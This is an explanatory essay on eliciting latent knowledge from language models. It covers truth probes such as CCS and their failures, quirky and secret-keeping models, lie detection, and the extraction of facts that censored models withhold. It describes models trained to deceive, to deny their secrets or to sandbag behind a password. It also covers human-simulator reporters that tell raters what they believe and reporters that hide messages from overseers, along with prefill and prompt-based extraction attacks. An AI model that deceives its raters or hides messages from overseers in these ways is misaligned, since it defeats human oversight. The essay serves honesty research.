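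Christiano thought that everything depended on one empirical hypothesis, that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss". Training reduces the loss, which for a reporter measures disagreement with the labels. "Minimize loss" here means using everything the model knows to give whichever answer will match the label. Since labels contain mistakes, a reporter that predicts the labels can score slightly better than an honest one, so honesty has to be simpler for training to favor it. Christiano did not find Burns's case for this hypothesis very convincing.

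Christiano still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, "at least for some time past human level". Burns put his own odds at roughly 75–80% and guessed that Christiano's might be around 60%. These odds are for slightly different claims. Burns's hypothesis was that a superhuman model will represent truth much as current models do, or that developers could easily make it do so through prompting or changes to its training. Most of his probability came from the second possibility. Both men were also guessing about models that did not exist yet.

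Burns also thought methods without labels have an advantage, because they treat questions within and beyond human knowledge alike, so success on the first kind is some evidence about the second. Christiano replied that these methods mostly work when the truth is simple to represent, which is also when an ordinary probe trained with labels works.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and his colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. For each yes-or-no question, they write two texts that differ only in the last word, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the model and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the final word, so they rescale each set separately, subtracting its average and dividing by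 its standard deviation.

A linear probe then assigns a probability p⁺ to the text that ends in "Yes" and p⁻ to the text that ends in "No". The fitting procedure looks for the probe weights that make this loss as small as possible, summed over all questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, and the second term penalises this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be low. For example:

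| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its final answer. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes. Swapping the two probabilities in that row leaves the loss the same but changes the answer to no. The loss therefore cannot determine which end of the direction is "true", so the researchers choose the labelling that gets more than half of a labelled set right.

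On six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers by 4% on average. It also stayed accurate when the prompts led the models to answer wrongly. This surprised many people, because it had not been clear that anyone could separate true from false using unlabelled activations. Christiano was more cautious. He estimated that CCS closed about half of the gap between the models' direct answers and a probe trained with labels, and he thought it unsurprising that the activations would contain a feature close to what the model was about to output.

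### Arbitrary features pass the same test

The following year, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains the letter z, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the letter z has nothing to do with the answers. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of a question. Their second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any such property, there is another probe that follows the property and has the same loss, after correcting a small asymmetry in the formula.

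The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can express them or that the fitting procedure would find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

They began with prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative. The label-free methods did well on these prompts. Then they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two methods even simpler than CCS, principal component analysis (which finds the direction along which the activations vary most) and a clustering algorithm, now sorted the prompts by their last word. CCS's results varied with its random starting weights, and in many runs it predicted the added word perfectly.

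No real dataset has such a feature, but text often includes people's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues next added to the prompt a character called Alice, described as an expert, and a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion again chosen at random. All the label-free methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed the same pattern, but the result was as clear only when Alice stated her opinion several times.

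In another version, Alice never states an opinion on the question. The prompt only mentions that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then got the texts about companies wrong, as Alice would have, and answered correctly about everything else. The two simpler methods were still accurate here.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS uses the logic of negation. Its predictions matched those of principal component analysis, which ignores that logic, more often than the predictions of two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes everything the two texts share.

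In reply to Burns's claim that there are few truth-like features, they argue that it is useful for a model to represent many people's beliefs. Knowing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as different superstitions, would help it predict text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the Alice experiments may not track Alice's beliefs. It could instead detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word attributed to her. CCS would still fail as a method for finding truth, but we would learn less from the experiments about how models represent other people.

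### What is left of the argument

The premise about negation fails, at least in the form that CCS uses. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger consistency requirements to rule out features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people. The premise about simplicity survives, because a probe fitted with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, including those with Alice's opinion in the prompt. The model still represented the truth about the reviews linearly, but it was not the most prominent feature.

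The dispute over the number of truth-like features may matter less than it seems, because choosing one feature out of a million takes only about 20 bits, and a few dozen labelled questions can supply that many. However, labels can only separate features that differ on the labelled questions. A flat-earther's beliefs are wrong on some easy questions, so a handful of labels rules them out. But a well-informed rater's beliefs, like those of the engineer who checked code, fit every correct label, so labels alone are not enough to exclude them. So the one bit that Burns thought would be left is the hardest to get.

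Burns suspected that current models represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for the model's own view would appear only in models that know more than people. Experiments on today's models can test whether the truth is easy to extract when a model's output departs from it, but they cannot easily test whether the extracted answer is the model's own belief or an accurate model of what people believe.

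### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 12 sets of two-choice questions and gave every question two labels, one correct and one based on a plausible mistake. In the addition set, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so "31 + 25 = 66" counts as true. In the set on regional capitals, the mistake is to assume that the biggest city is the capital. They then fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, on each set separately. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make the mistake when it mentions Bob.

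Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how the models represent knowledge. If knowledge is context-dependent, the model represents the correct answer only when Alice is in the prompt, and no probe can recover it from a prompt about Bob. If knowledge is context-independent, the model represents both characters' answers whichever character is in the prompt. If the model is a "chameleon", it always represents either the truth or the views of some typical persona, then adjusts its output to suit the character. The second hypothesis would be good news for the optimist, and so would the third, provided that any typical persona the model represents is truthful.

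To tell them apart, they fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly, and applied them to Bob's. They measured success as a share of the gap between two reference scores:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three are AUROCs against the correct answers. The floor comes from a probe that imitates Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts. A share of 0% means the new probe does no better than the floor, and 100% means it matches the ceiling.

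The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues also fitted a probe to Bob's mistaken answers on his own prompts, and when they applied it to Alice's prompts, it did not follow the model's output. This favours context-independent knowledge, because a model that only adapted to its context would not be expected to represent Bob's mistakes when Alice is present.

The harder test uses only easy questions for fitting, because those are the ones that people can label reliably. Mallen and colleagues defined difficulty by measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city. They fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about 75% of the gap. Other methods recovered less:

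| Probe | Fitted on | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between average activations, on contrast pairs | Alice, easy, with labels | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy, with labels | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy, labels only to choose direction | 54% |
| CCS | all questions, labels only to choose direction | 15% |

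The last row counts against Burns's hope for label-free methods. Their supposed advantage is that one can fit them on everything, including questions nobody can label, but doing so here made CCS much worse. CCS was less accurate on average than probes trained with labels, but more predictable. It rarely switched to following the model's output when the prompt changed from Alice to Bob, and how well it did on Alice's easy questions predicted how well it would do on Bob's hard ones.

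Some of this success depends on choices that are easy to get wrong. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on the later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say, so on Bob's prompts they repeated his mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on Alice's own questions, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Probes also did worse when the wording varied. With at least ten prompt styles instead of one, the share that CCS recovered on the Mistral model fell from 67% to about zero, while the best probe that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

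The fine-tuning method mattered a little. In the main experiments, Mallen and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, which might leave the model's original knowledge unusually intact. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% (both figures exclude the largest model).

They also tried to flag untruthful behaviour without extracting the truth from the model. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case lay from that normal pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector would be useful even if the truth were hard to extract.

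The quirky models favor the optimistic view in one respect, because fine-tuning them to answer correctly for Alice helped preserve their representation of the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a different kind of model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth, and give false answers only on questions that people can't check. A human simulator is one example. On easy questions, such a model would give the same answers as a quirky model gives for Alice, so a probe fitted there could pick up the wrong mechanism.

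### Secrets that models were trained to keep

The quirky models give wrong answers, but they were not trained to deny knowing the right ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three models to hide what they know. The first hints at a secret word but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, and denies that there is one. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender, which it had to infer from the training examples, and denies knowing the gender when asked. A smaller language model acts as auditor and tries to guess the secret from the output of each extraction method.

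The most effective methods were prefill attacks, which do not use the model's activations. The researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. On direct questions, these attacks let the auditor guess the hidden instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time. They worked much less well for the secret word, because the fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the word in English. Asking for it in another language helped.

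Methods that read the activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less, probably because a model can refuse to reveal its secret without using it. When Cywiński and colleagues asked for the secret directly, it was present in the activations for only some of the replies. Burns had similarly worried that a model might not compute whether a given statement is true. The truth can be easy to extract when the model needs it for its answer, but the activations may not contain it otherwise.

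Early results for reading activations were also inflated. Cywiński and colleagues first trained the word and gender models only on examples related to the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations. When they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, the activation methods became much less effective at recovering the secret word.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a more flexible reader on the same secret-keeping models. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The researcher puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, adds one activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, and then asks, for example, what the secret word is. They rescale v first, so that it has the same length as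 h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In each, the oracle answers questions about another model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after the point where the activations came from. None of the activations came from a secret-keeping model.

The oracle was right about the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting attacks on two of the three tasks. Training one took 10 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. After that, answering each new question takes almost no compute and, unlike training a probe,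 doesn't require a labelled dataset.

With a 21% success rate, the oracle is still wrong about the secret word about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express doubt. They also informally tested oracles against simple prompting at detecting made-up answers, and simple prompting did well.

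It is also hard to tell what a correct answer from an oracle shows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the text that produced the activations and answer from that, without reading anything the model had worked out for itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by teaching models facts about 100 invented people and then giving them only a name. The oracles for open-weight models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. So the oracles do recover something that was not in the text, but the open-weight models gave the right attribute more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

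### Asking the model again

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares methods across five settings in which Claude models state things they apparently know to be false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question about capturing WiFi credentials correctly for a security expert, but incorrectly for someone who wants to steal a neighbour's password. In another, a fine-tuned model solves maths problems properly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers barred the methods from using labels from the settings themselves, because the cases that matter most are those where people can't check the answer.

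The models were initially honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them on unrelated topics to answer honestly when a prompt encourages deception raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Showing a model its own statement and asking whether it was true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when the honesty-tuned model was the judge. Truth probes and adding an "honesty" direction to the activations both did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

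This supports the optimist's claim that the truth is easy to extract, but it weakens the case for reading the truth from activations. A model's judgment of its own statement is itself an output, and the pessimist distrusts outputs. Wang and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies in other contexts, such as when acting as a lie detector. A model trained to stay consistent across contexts might not reveal its lies when asked to judge them.

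Training a detector doesn't seem to help much either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies told by open-source models. On kinds of lies not covered in training, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors.

All the results on deliberately dishonest models depend on whether the models still believe the truth. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, reports that many existing models of this kind do not clearly do so. Fine-tuning a model to say that the sky is green might produce a model that lies, one that now believes the sky is green, or one that repeats the sentence by reflex. If the model no longer represents the truth, a lie detector that finds nothing hasn't failed. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models and checked their hidden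 beliefs in the reasoning the models write before answering.

### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

Censored models provide a more natural test, because their developers trained them for their own purposes. Chinese open-weight models often refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them falsely. Sometimes they answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such topics and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They took the facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and had another model verify them.

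Researchers asked two Qwen3 models each question about China ten times and counted how many of the relevant facts the answers included. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, improved most, from 26% of the facts by default to 73% after fine-tuning on general honesty examples unrelated to China. Since those examples did not contain the facts, the model must have known them already.

Two methods needed no training or access to the model's internals. One put 16 earlier questions with truthful answers in the prompt. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored Chinese AI gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. Both also worked on far larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked so well on the secret-keeping models, made the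 answers less honest than the default. An attack that works on a laboratory model may not work on one that learned to withhold information during commercial training.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the false statements. They fitted it on 306 pairs in which the statement was identical but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and inaccurate information in the other. The probe was nearly as good as asking the model on the smaller Qwen and somewhat worse on the larger one, but it took much less compute. Its success suggests that the models represent censored statements as false even as they make them. When a model was shown its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate, it judged almost as well as the uncensored model.

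These findings show that developers can train a model to withhold what it knows, as the pessimist fears, and that sixteen examples in a prompt can undo much of that training. Some of the effect has little to do with honesty, since filling the prompt with ordinary chat questions also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Both may simply disrupt the censorship. The choice of questions also makes recovery look easier, because Casademunt and colleagues favored questions the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. No method removed all the falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues think such simple methods may have worked on the largest models only because the censorship training was weak.

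## Why might the gap be bad news?

The censored Qwen models answered falsely because their developers wanted them to. A pessimist expects ordinary training to produce something similar that nobody wanted. Raters score a model's answers, and raters can be wrong. If a model works out what they believe, it can earn high scores by telling them that, whatever it represents as true. The argument has four premises:

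1. The model represents facts that its raters don't know or have wrong.
2. The model also represents what its raters believe.
3. Developers can reward an answer only according to what the raters make of it.
4. In training, a model that gives the raters' answer scores at least as well as one that gives the answer it represents as true.

If all four hold, training may produce a model that gives the raters' answer whenever that answer differs from the truth. When a model represents the truth but states a falsehood, that may then be a sign that this has already happened.

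### The parts of a human simulator

A human simulator needs to model both the world and the rater, and to answer according to its model of the rater when the two models disagree. In the SmartVault example, the AI has to represent that the diamond is fake, predict that the viewer will mistake it for the real one, and answer as the viewer would.

An AI that doesn't represent the video as fake makes an honest mistake. An AI with no model of the rater may still answer falsely, but its errors won't follow what people believe. An AI that represents both the fake and the rater can tell the viewer that the video is misleading if its model of the rater doesn't influence its answer.

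When a probe finds the truth represented in a language model that answered falsely, that is evidence that the language model has a model of the world, at least in the sense that an observer can decode the fact. Something other than the represented truth must have determined what the language model wrote, but the false answer doesn't show that it was a model of the rater.

Language models probably have at least the beginnings of a model of people, since it helps them predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues think that if developers train the predictor and the reporter together, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. But they concentrate on a reporter that learns to model people from scratch, because they expect that to be harder to prevent. If a method only stops the reporter from reusing an existing model, the reporter could still build its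 own.

### When every label is right

The simplest training strategy uses only the easy cases, where the two reporters agree. Christiano and colleagues make the difference between the reporters precise by assuming that the AI and the human viewer both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The AI's net might include the voltage on a wire or the contents of every point in the room, while the viewer's net has more familiar variables, such as where the diamond is.

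The direct translator computes each of the viewer's variables from the AI's variables and uses them to answer. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the AI's network and reasons about them as the viewer would. In the easy cases both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post for general readers, the AI "will make its decision for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin."

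More questions of the same kind don't distinguish the two reporters, since they agree on those too. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for labels that are right where a viewer would be wrong. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A viewer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives an answer that contradicts the operator's label, while the direct translator's answer matches it.

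However, a reporter could also simulate a more diligent viewer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would match the operator's labels and go wrong only when the AI uses an attack no person would think of, such as one that exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach the labellers more science, which raises the standard again. But the problem returns wherever the AI has learned something the assistants cannot explain with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why.

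### When some labels are predictably wrong

If raters make predictable mistakes, the simulator fits their labels better than the translator does, because it copies the mistakes. How much this matters depends on the number of labels and on how complex each reporter is. The numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose raters label 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and get 30 wrong because they always miss bugs that involve leap years. The human simulator predicts all 1,000 labels. If the model represents the truth about every piece of code, the direct translator predicts 970.

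The usual training loss amounts to charging a reporter log₂(1/p) bits for each label, where p is the probability it gave to that label. A label that the reporter was certain of costs nothing, and one to which it gave a probability of one half costs one bit. If the translator were certain of all its answers, each wrong label would cost it an infinite amount. Its best option is to put 97% on its own answer every time, which costs

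970 × log₂(1/0.97) + 30 × log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 42.6 + 151.8 ≈ 194 bits

This is 1,000 times the entropy of a 3% error rate, which is about 0.194 bits. The general formula for the entropy of an error rate e is

H(e) = e × log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1/(1 − e))

The simulator can be certain of every label, so it pays nothing.

Bits can also measure a reporter's complexity, as the length of its shortest description. Suppose training favours the reporter with the smallest total of its complexity and the bits needed to encode the labels using it. Training then favours the simulator if it is less than 194 bits, or about 24 characters of plain text, more complex than the translator. Nobody could describe how a person reasons in 24 characters, so training would favour a translator that reads the truth off a single direction over a simulator that had to model people from scratch. But if the network already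 models people, the simulator needs only a way to point to that model, which might take fewer than 194 bits.

The number of bits by which the simulator can be more complex and still win grows in proportion to the number of labels:

| Wrong labels per 1,000 | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 194 | 1,944 | 19,439 |
| 10 | 81 | 808 | 8,079 |
| 1 | 11 | 114 | 1,141 |
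| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Collecting more labels from the same raters therefore makes things worse, because the translator's penalty keeps rising while the simulator's complexity stays the same. If the labels contain no errors, the allowance is zero for any number of labels, and training favors the simpler reporter.

The simulator has an advantage only if the mistakes are predictable. If the 30 errors were random, it could not predict them, and both reporters would have a penalty of 194 bits. If it could predict 20 of the 30, its penalty for the other 10 would be about 81 bits, and its advantage would shrink to about 114 bits.

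Real training does not add up description lengths like this, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off. Christiano and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a margin of error. If training would find the honest reporter with perfect labels, it would also do so with labels that contain few enough errors. They suggest several ways to stay within the margin. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful questions unlabelled. Developers could recheck the few labels that most affect how the reporter answers disputed questions. They could also penalise an answer only when people are sure that another answer is better.

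Penalising only clear errors would also help with wording. According to a comment under Christiano's post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many strings of text express the same correct answer, and the model has to pick the one a person would use. This gives a model that predicts people an advantage even if the raters get every fact right. According to a comment under a follow-up post, *a problem and three ideas*, the honest model and the human-predicting model must score exactly equally, because otherwise the human-predicting one does better wherever the labels are wrong. That is stricter than necessary if the honest model is simpler, since its simplicity can make up for a few labelling errors.

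### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument. They describe a model's surroundings as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the true answer, the model's answer and the evaluator's best guess. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's guess, and 0 otherwise. They call a model robustly capable on a range of situations if it gives the answer with the highest expected reward in each one.

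Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the model can predict, every robustly capable model is dishonest. For example, suppose the engineer who labels code always misses leap-year bugs. When the model sees code with such a bug, its best guess about the code is "incorrect", but its best guess about the engineer's label is "correct". Only "correct" earns the reward, so a robustly capable model gives that answer without believing it. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 3% of code at random, the true label is still the most likely one for any piece of code, so the honest answer has the highest expected reward.

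This theorem needs only one predictable mistake, whereas one predictable mistake in 1,000 labels gave the simulator an allowance of only 11 bits. The difference arises because the theorem defines a "capable" model as one that gets the best possible score. A real model could be honest and score very slightly lower. The proof also applies only to the model's answers in situations that come up during training. A model that answered honestly about everything except leap-year bugs would also meet the theorem's conditions.

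Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If a training strategy is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Because the evaluator is always right during training, the same answers are best for both goals, and you can't tell from the rewards which goal a model has. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce a model that always aims to match the evaluator, since that model gets the highest possible reward in training. When this model later sees code with a bug that the engineer would miss, it answers "correct".

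The weather reporter can fail in the same way. Suppose its developers check its answers about wind against a weather station's anemometer, which works throughout training but later jams at "no wind". If the reporter learns of the jam, an honest answer would be its best guess from the rainfall and temperature, but an evaluation simulator would answer "no wind" to match the anemometer.

Feedback is still useful where evaluators can tell what is true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a model is capable enough and its observations suffice to identify the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Even a model that lacks some information does best by giving its honest guess, provided the reward depends on the truth. In their example, a football referee earns a reward for each call that infallible video reviewers find correct after the match. His best policy is to call what he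 believes, even though his linesmen sometimes mislead him.

However, the reward stops when training ends. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the winner receives it. A deployed model receives no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

### What the theorems leave open

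Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Theorem 5.2 therefore assumes that training may produce any robustly capable model, and the proof includes the evaluation simulator among these. An honest model is another. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of getting an honest model. It applies to a strategy that produces one 999 times in 1,000 as well as to a strategy that does so once in 1,000.

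Gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others, so real training is unlikely to favor them all equally. Optimists hypothesize that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss" and therefore easier to find. If they are right, training could reliably produce honest models without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also covers only strategies that judge a model by its behaviour. It would not apply to developers who could see which answer a model represents as true and reward the model for giving it. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. A truth probe could provide this feedback, but a probe fitted to people's labels may have found what people believe rather than what is true.

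Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. These assumptions simplify the problem, so dropping them is unlikely to help the optimist. If a model's concepts differ from ours, it has to translate them into ours to report honestly, and the translation may be complicated.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

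Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, to show how complicated the direct translator can be. In their example, the AI tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects with familiar behaviour, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. To answer a question about an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only a description of how objects behave, which grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator is therefore simpler, and a penalty on complexity would favour it even if every label were right.

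Penalising computation is more promising. The translator can reuse work that the AI has already done to predict the video, while the simulator has to carry out the viewer's reasoning. The simulator might still need less computation if that reasoning is easy enough, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training questions for which the translator would need less.

They also considered penalising a reporter that waits for the predicted video, because the AI usually works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. But sometimes the AI can tell what the viewer will believe before it can tell what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the AI can conclude that the viewer will think the diamond is safe, before it can tell whether the robber will take it.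 A reporter penalised for waiting could then report what the viewer will believe.

In early 2022, the center invited other people to propose solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, and then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* does the same for extra sensors and experiments. Some of the ideas and the ways they could fail are:

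| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state, even when the video stays the same | The simulator uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories the viewer would find believable |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with its task | The simulator hides messages to the second AI in its wording, or in answers to questions that nobody can check |
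| Penalise answers that change a lot when the AI's internal state changes a little | The AI might store its knowledge as sentences, so that adding "not" is a small change that reverses an honest answer |
| Show the labellers readings from extra sensors | The simulator predicts those readings as well |
| Train on labels from more and more careful evaluators, then extrapolate | The simulator learns to imitate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in training, who can still be fooled |

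Researchers are still pursuing extrapolation to better evaluators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality, conditioning it on the level, and then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered tagging each label with the quality of its evaluator, but worried that the model would learn what labels with each tag look like and then behave unreliably when given a tag that never occurs in training, such as the tag for an ideal evaluator.

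Several of these counterexamples work only if the simulator is much simpler or faster than the translator, so they depend on the same question as the optimist's hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues also reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one possible world in which it fails, however unlikely. The Alignment Research Center states that its counterexamples to sensors and experiments show only that failure is possible, and that it did not try to estimate the probability. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that some solution works in every case. The counterexamples are good reasons not to assume that a method will work on a far more capable AI, but they are weak evidence that any particular model is a human simulator.

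### Falsehoods that need no model of the rater

A model can also answer falsely because it copies what people write. GPT-3 could repeat the myth that breaking a mirror brings bad luck without any information about how raters would judge it. The gap on common misconceptions also appeared in GPT-2, which was not trained on human ratings.

In these cases, the model may represent the truth while a familiar phrase determines its answer. A single word can be enough, as the name "Bob" is for the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues trained. A pessimist could point out that these models learned to copy predictable errors in the labels while still representing the truth, much as Theorem 5.1 would suggest. But each model learned only one fixed kind of mistake, which is far less than learning to model what a person believes about questions in general.

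The pessimist can also argue that a model that copies what people write is already partly a human simulator, since it says what a person would say. Christiano and colleagues worry that as language models improve, it will become less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or only predict what a human would say. But a model that copies text repeats common errors, which people can find by checking well-known myths, while a model that simulates its raters makes new errors wherever the raters can be fooled. If an AI also chooses its actions by whether people will approve of the result, as in the SmartVault, its search would tend to find these new errors.

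A model that copies its training text and a model that simulates its raters would probably give the same answer to the ulcer question, because raters grow up with the same myths that appear in the text. Evidence for the pessimistic reading would have to show that a model's false answers follow its raters' beliefs where these differ from what most people write, and that training on ratings strengthens this tendency.

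## Does training teach models to answer for whoever rates them?

When a model represents the true cause of ulcers but still answers "spicy food", we cannot tell why from the answer alone. A misplaced output threshold explains some of these cases. There are three main candidate explanations for the rest.

The model may be copying a common error from its pretraining text, in which case raters play no part.

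A model that represents the truth but states a falsehood may be indifferent to the truth. If raters reward confident or agreeable answers, training can teach a model to answer in a way that no longer depends much on what it represents as true. The model can do this without any information about its raters, by repeating a habit that used to earn high scores.

Or it may be modelling the rater, as a human simulator does.

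Indifference would bear out half of the pessimist's claim, because training would have loosened the tie between the model's reports and its knowledge. Modelling the rater would bear out the rest. The three causes predict different things:

| Observation | Copying | Indifference | Modelling the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on ratings | falsehoods already present | rare | rare |
| Content of the falsehoods | errors common in text | whatever style of answer earned high scores | whatever this rater would accept |
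| New questions that the rater can check | still wrong | still wrong | right |
| The model comes to believe that its rater rewards something else | no change | no change | the answer changes |

Researchers can test the last row most cleanly, because they can change a model's belief about its rater without changing the question. All three causes could also operate in the same model.

### Copied errors and sycophancy

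The best evidence that models copy falsehoods from text comes from models that had only been pretrained. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), the largest models tested were generally the least truthful. This is expected if models learn popular falsehoods in pretraining, since larger models imitate text better and so would repeat those falsehoods more faithfully. GPT-2's gap on misconceptions is also consistent with this explanation.

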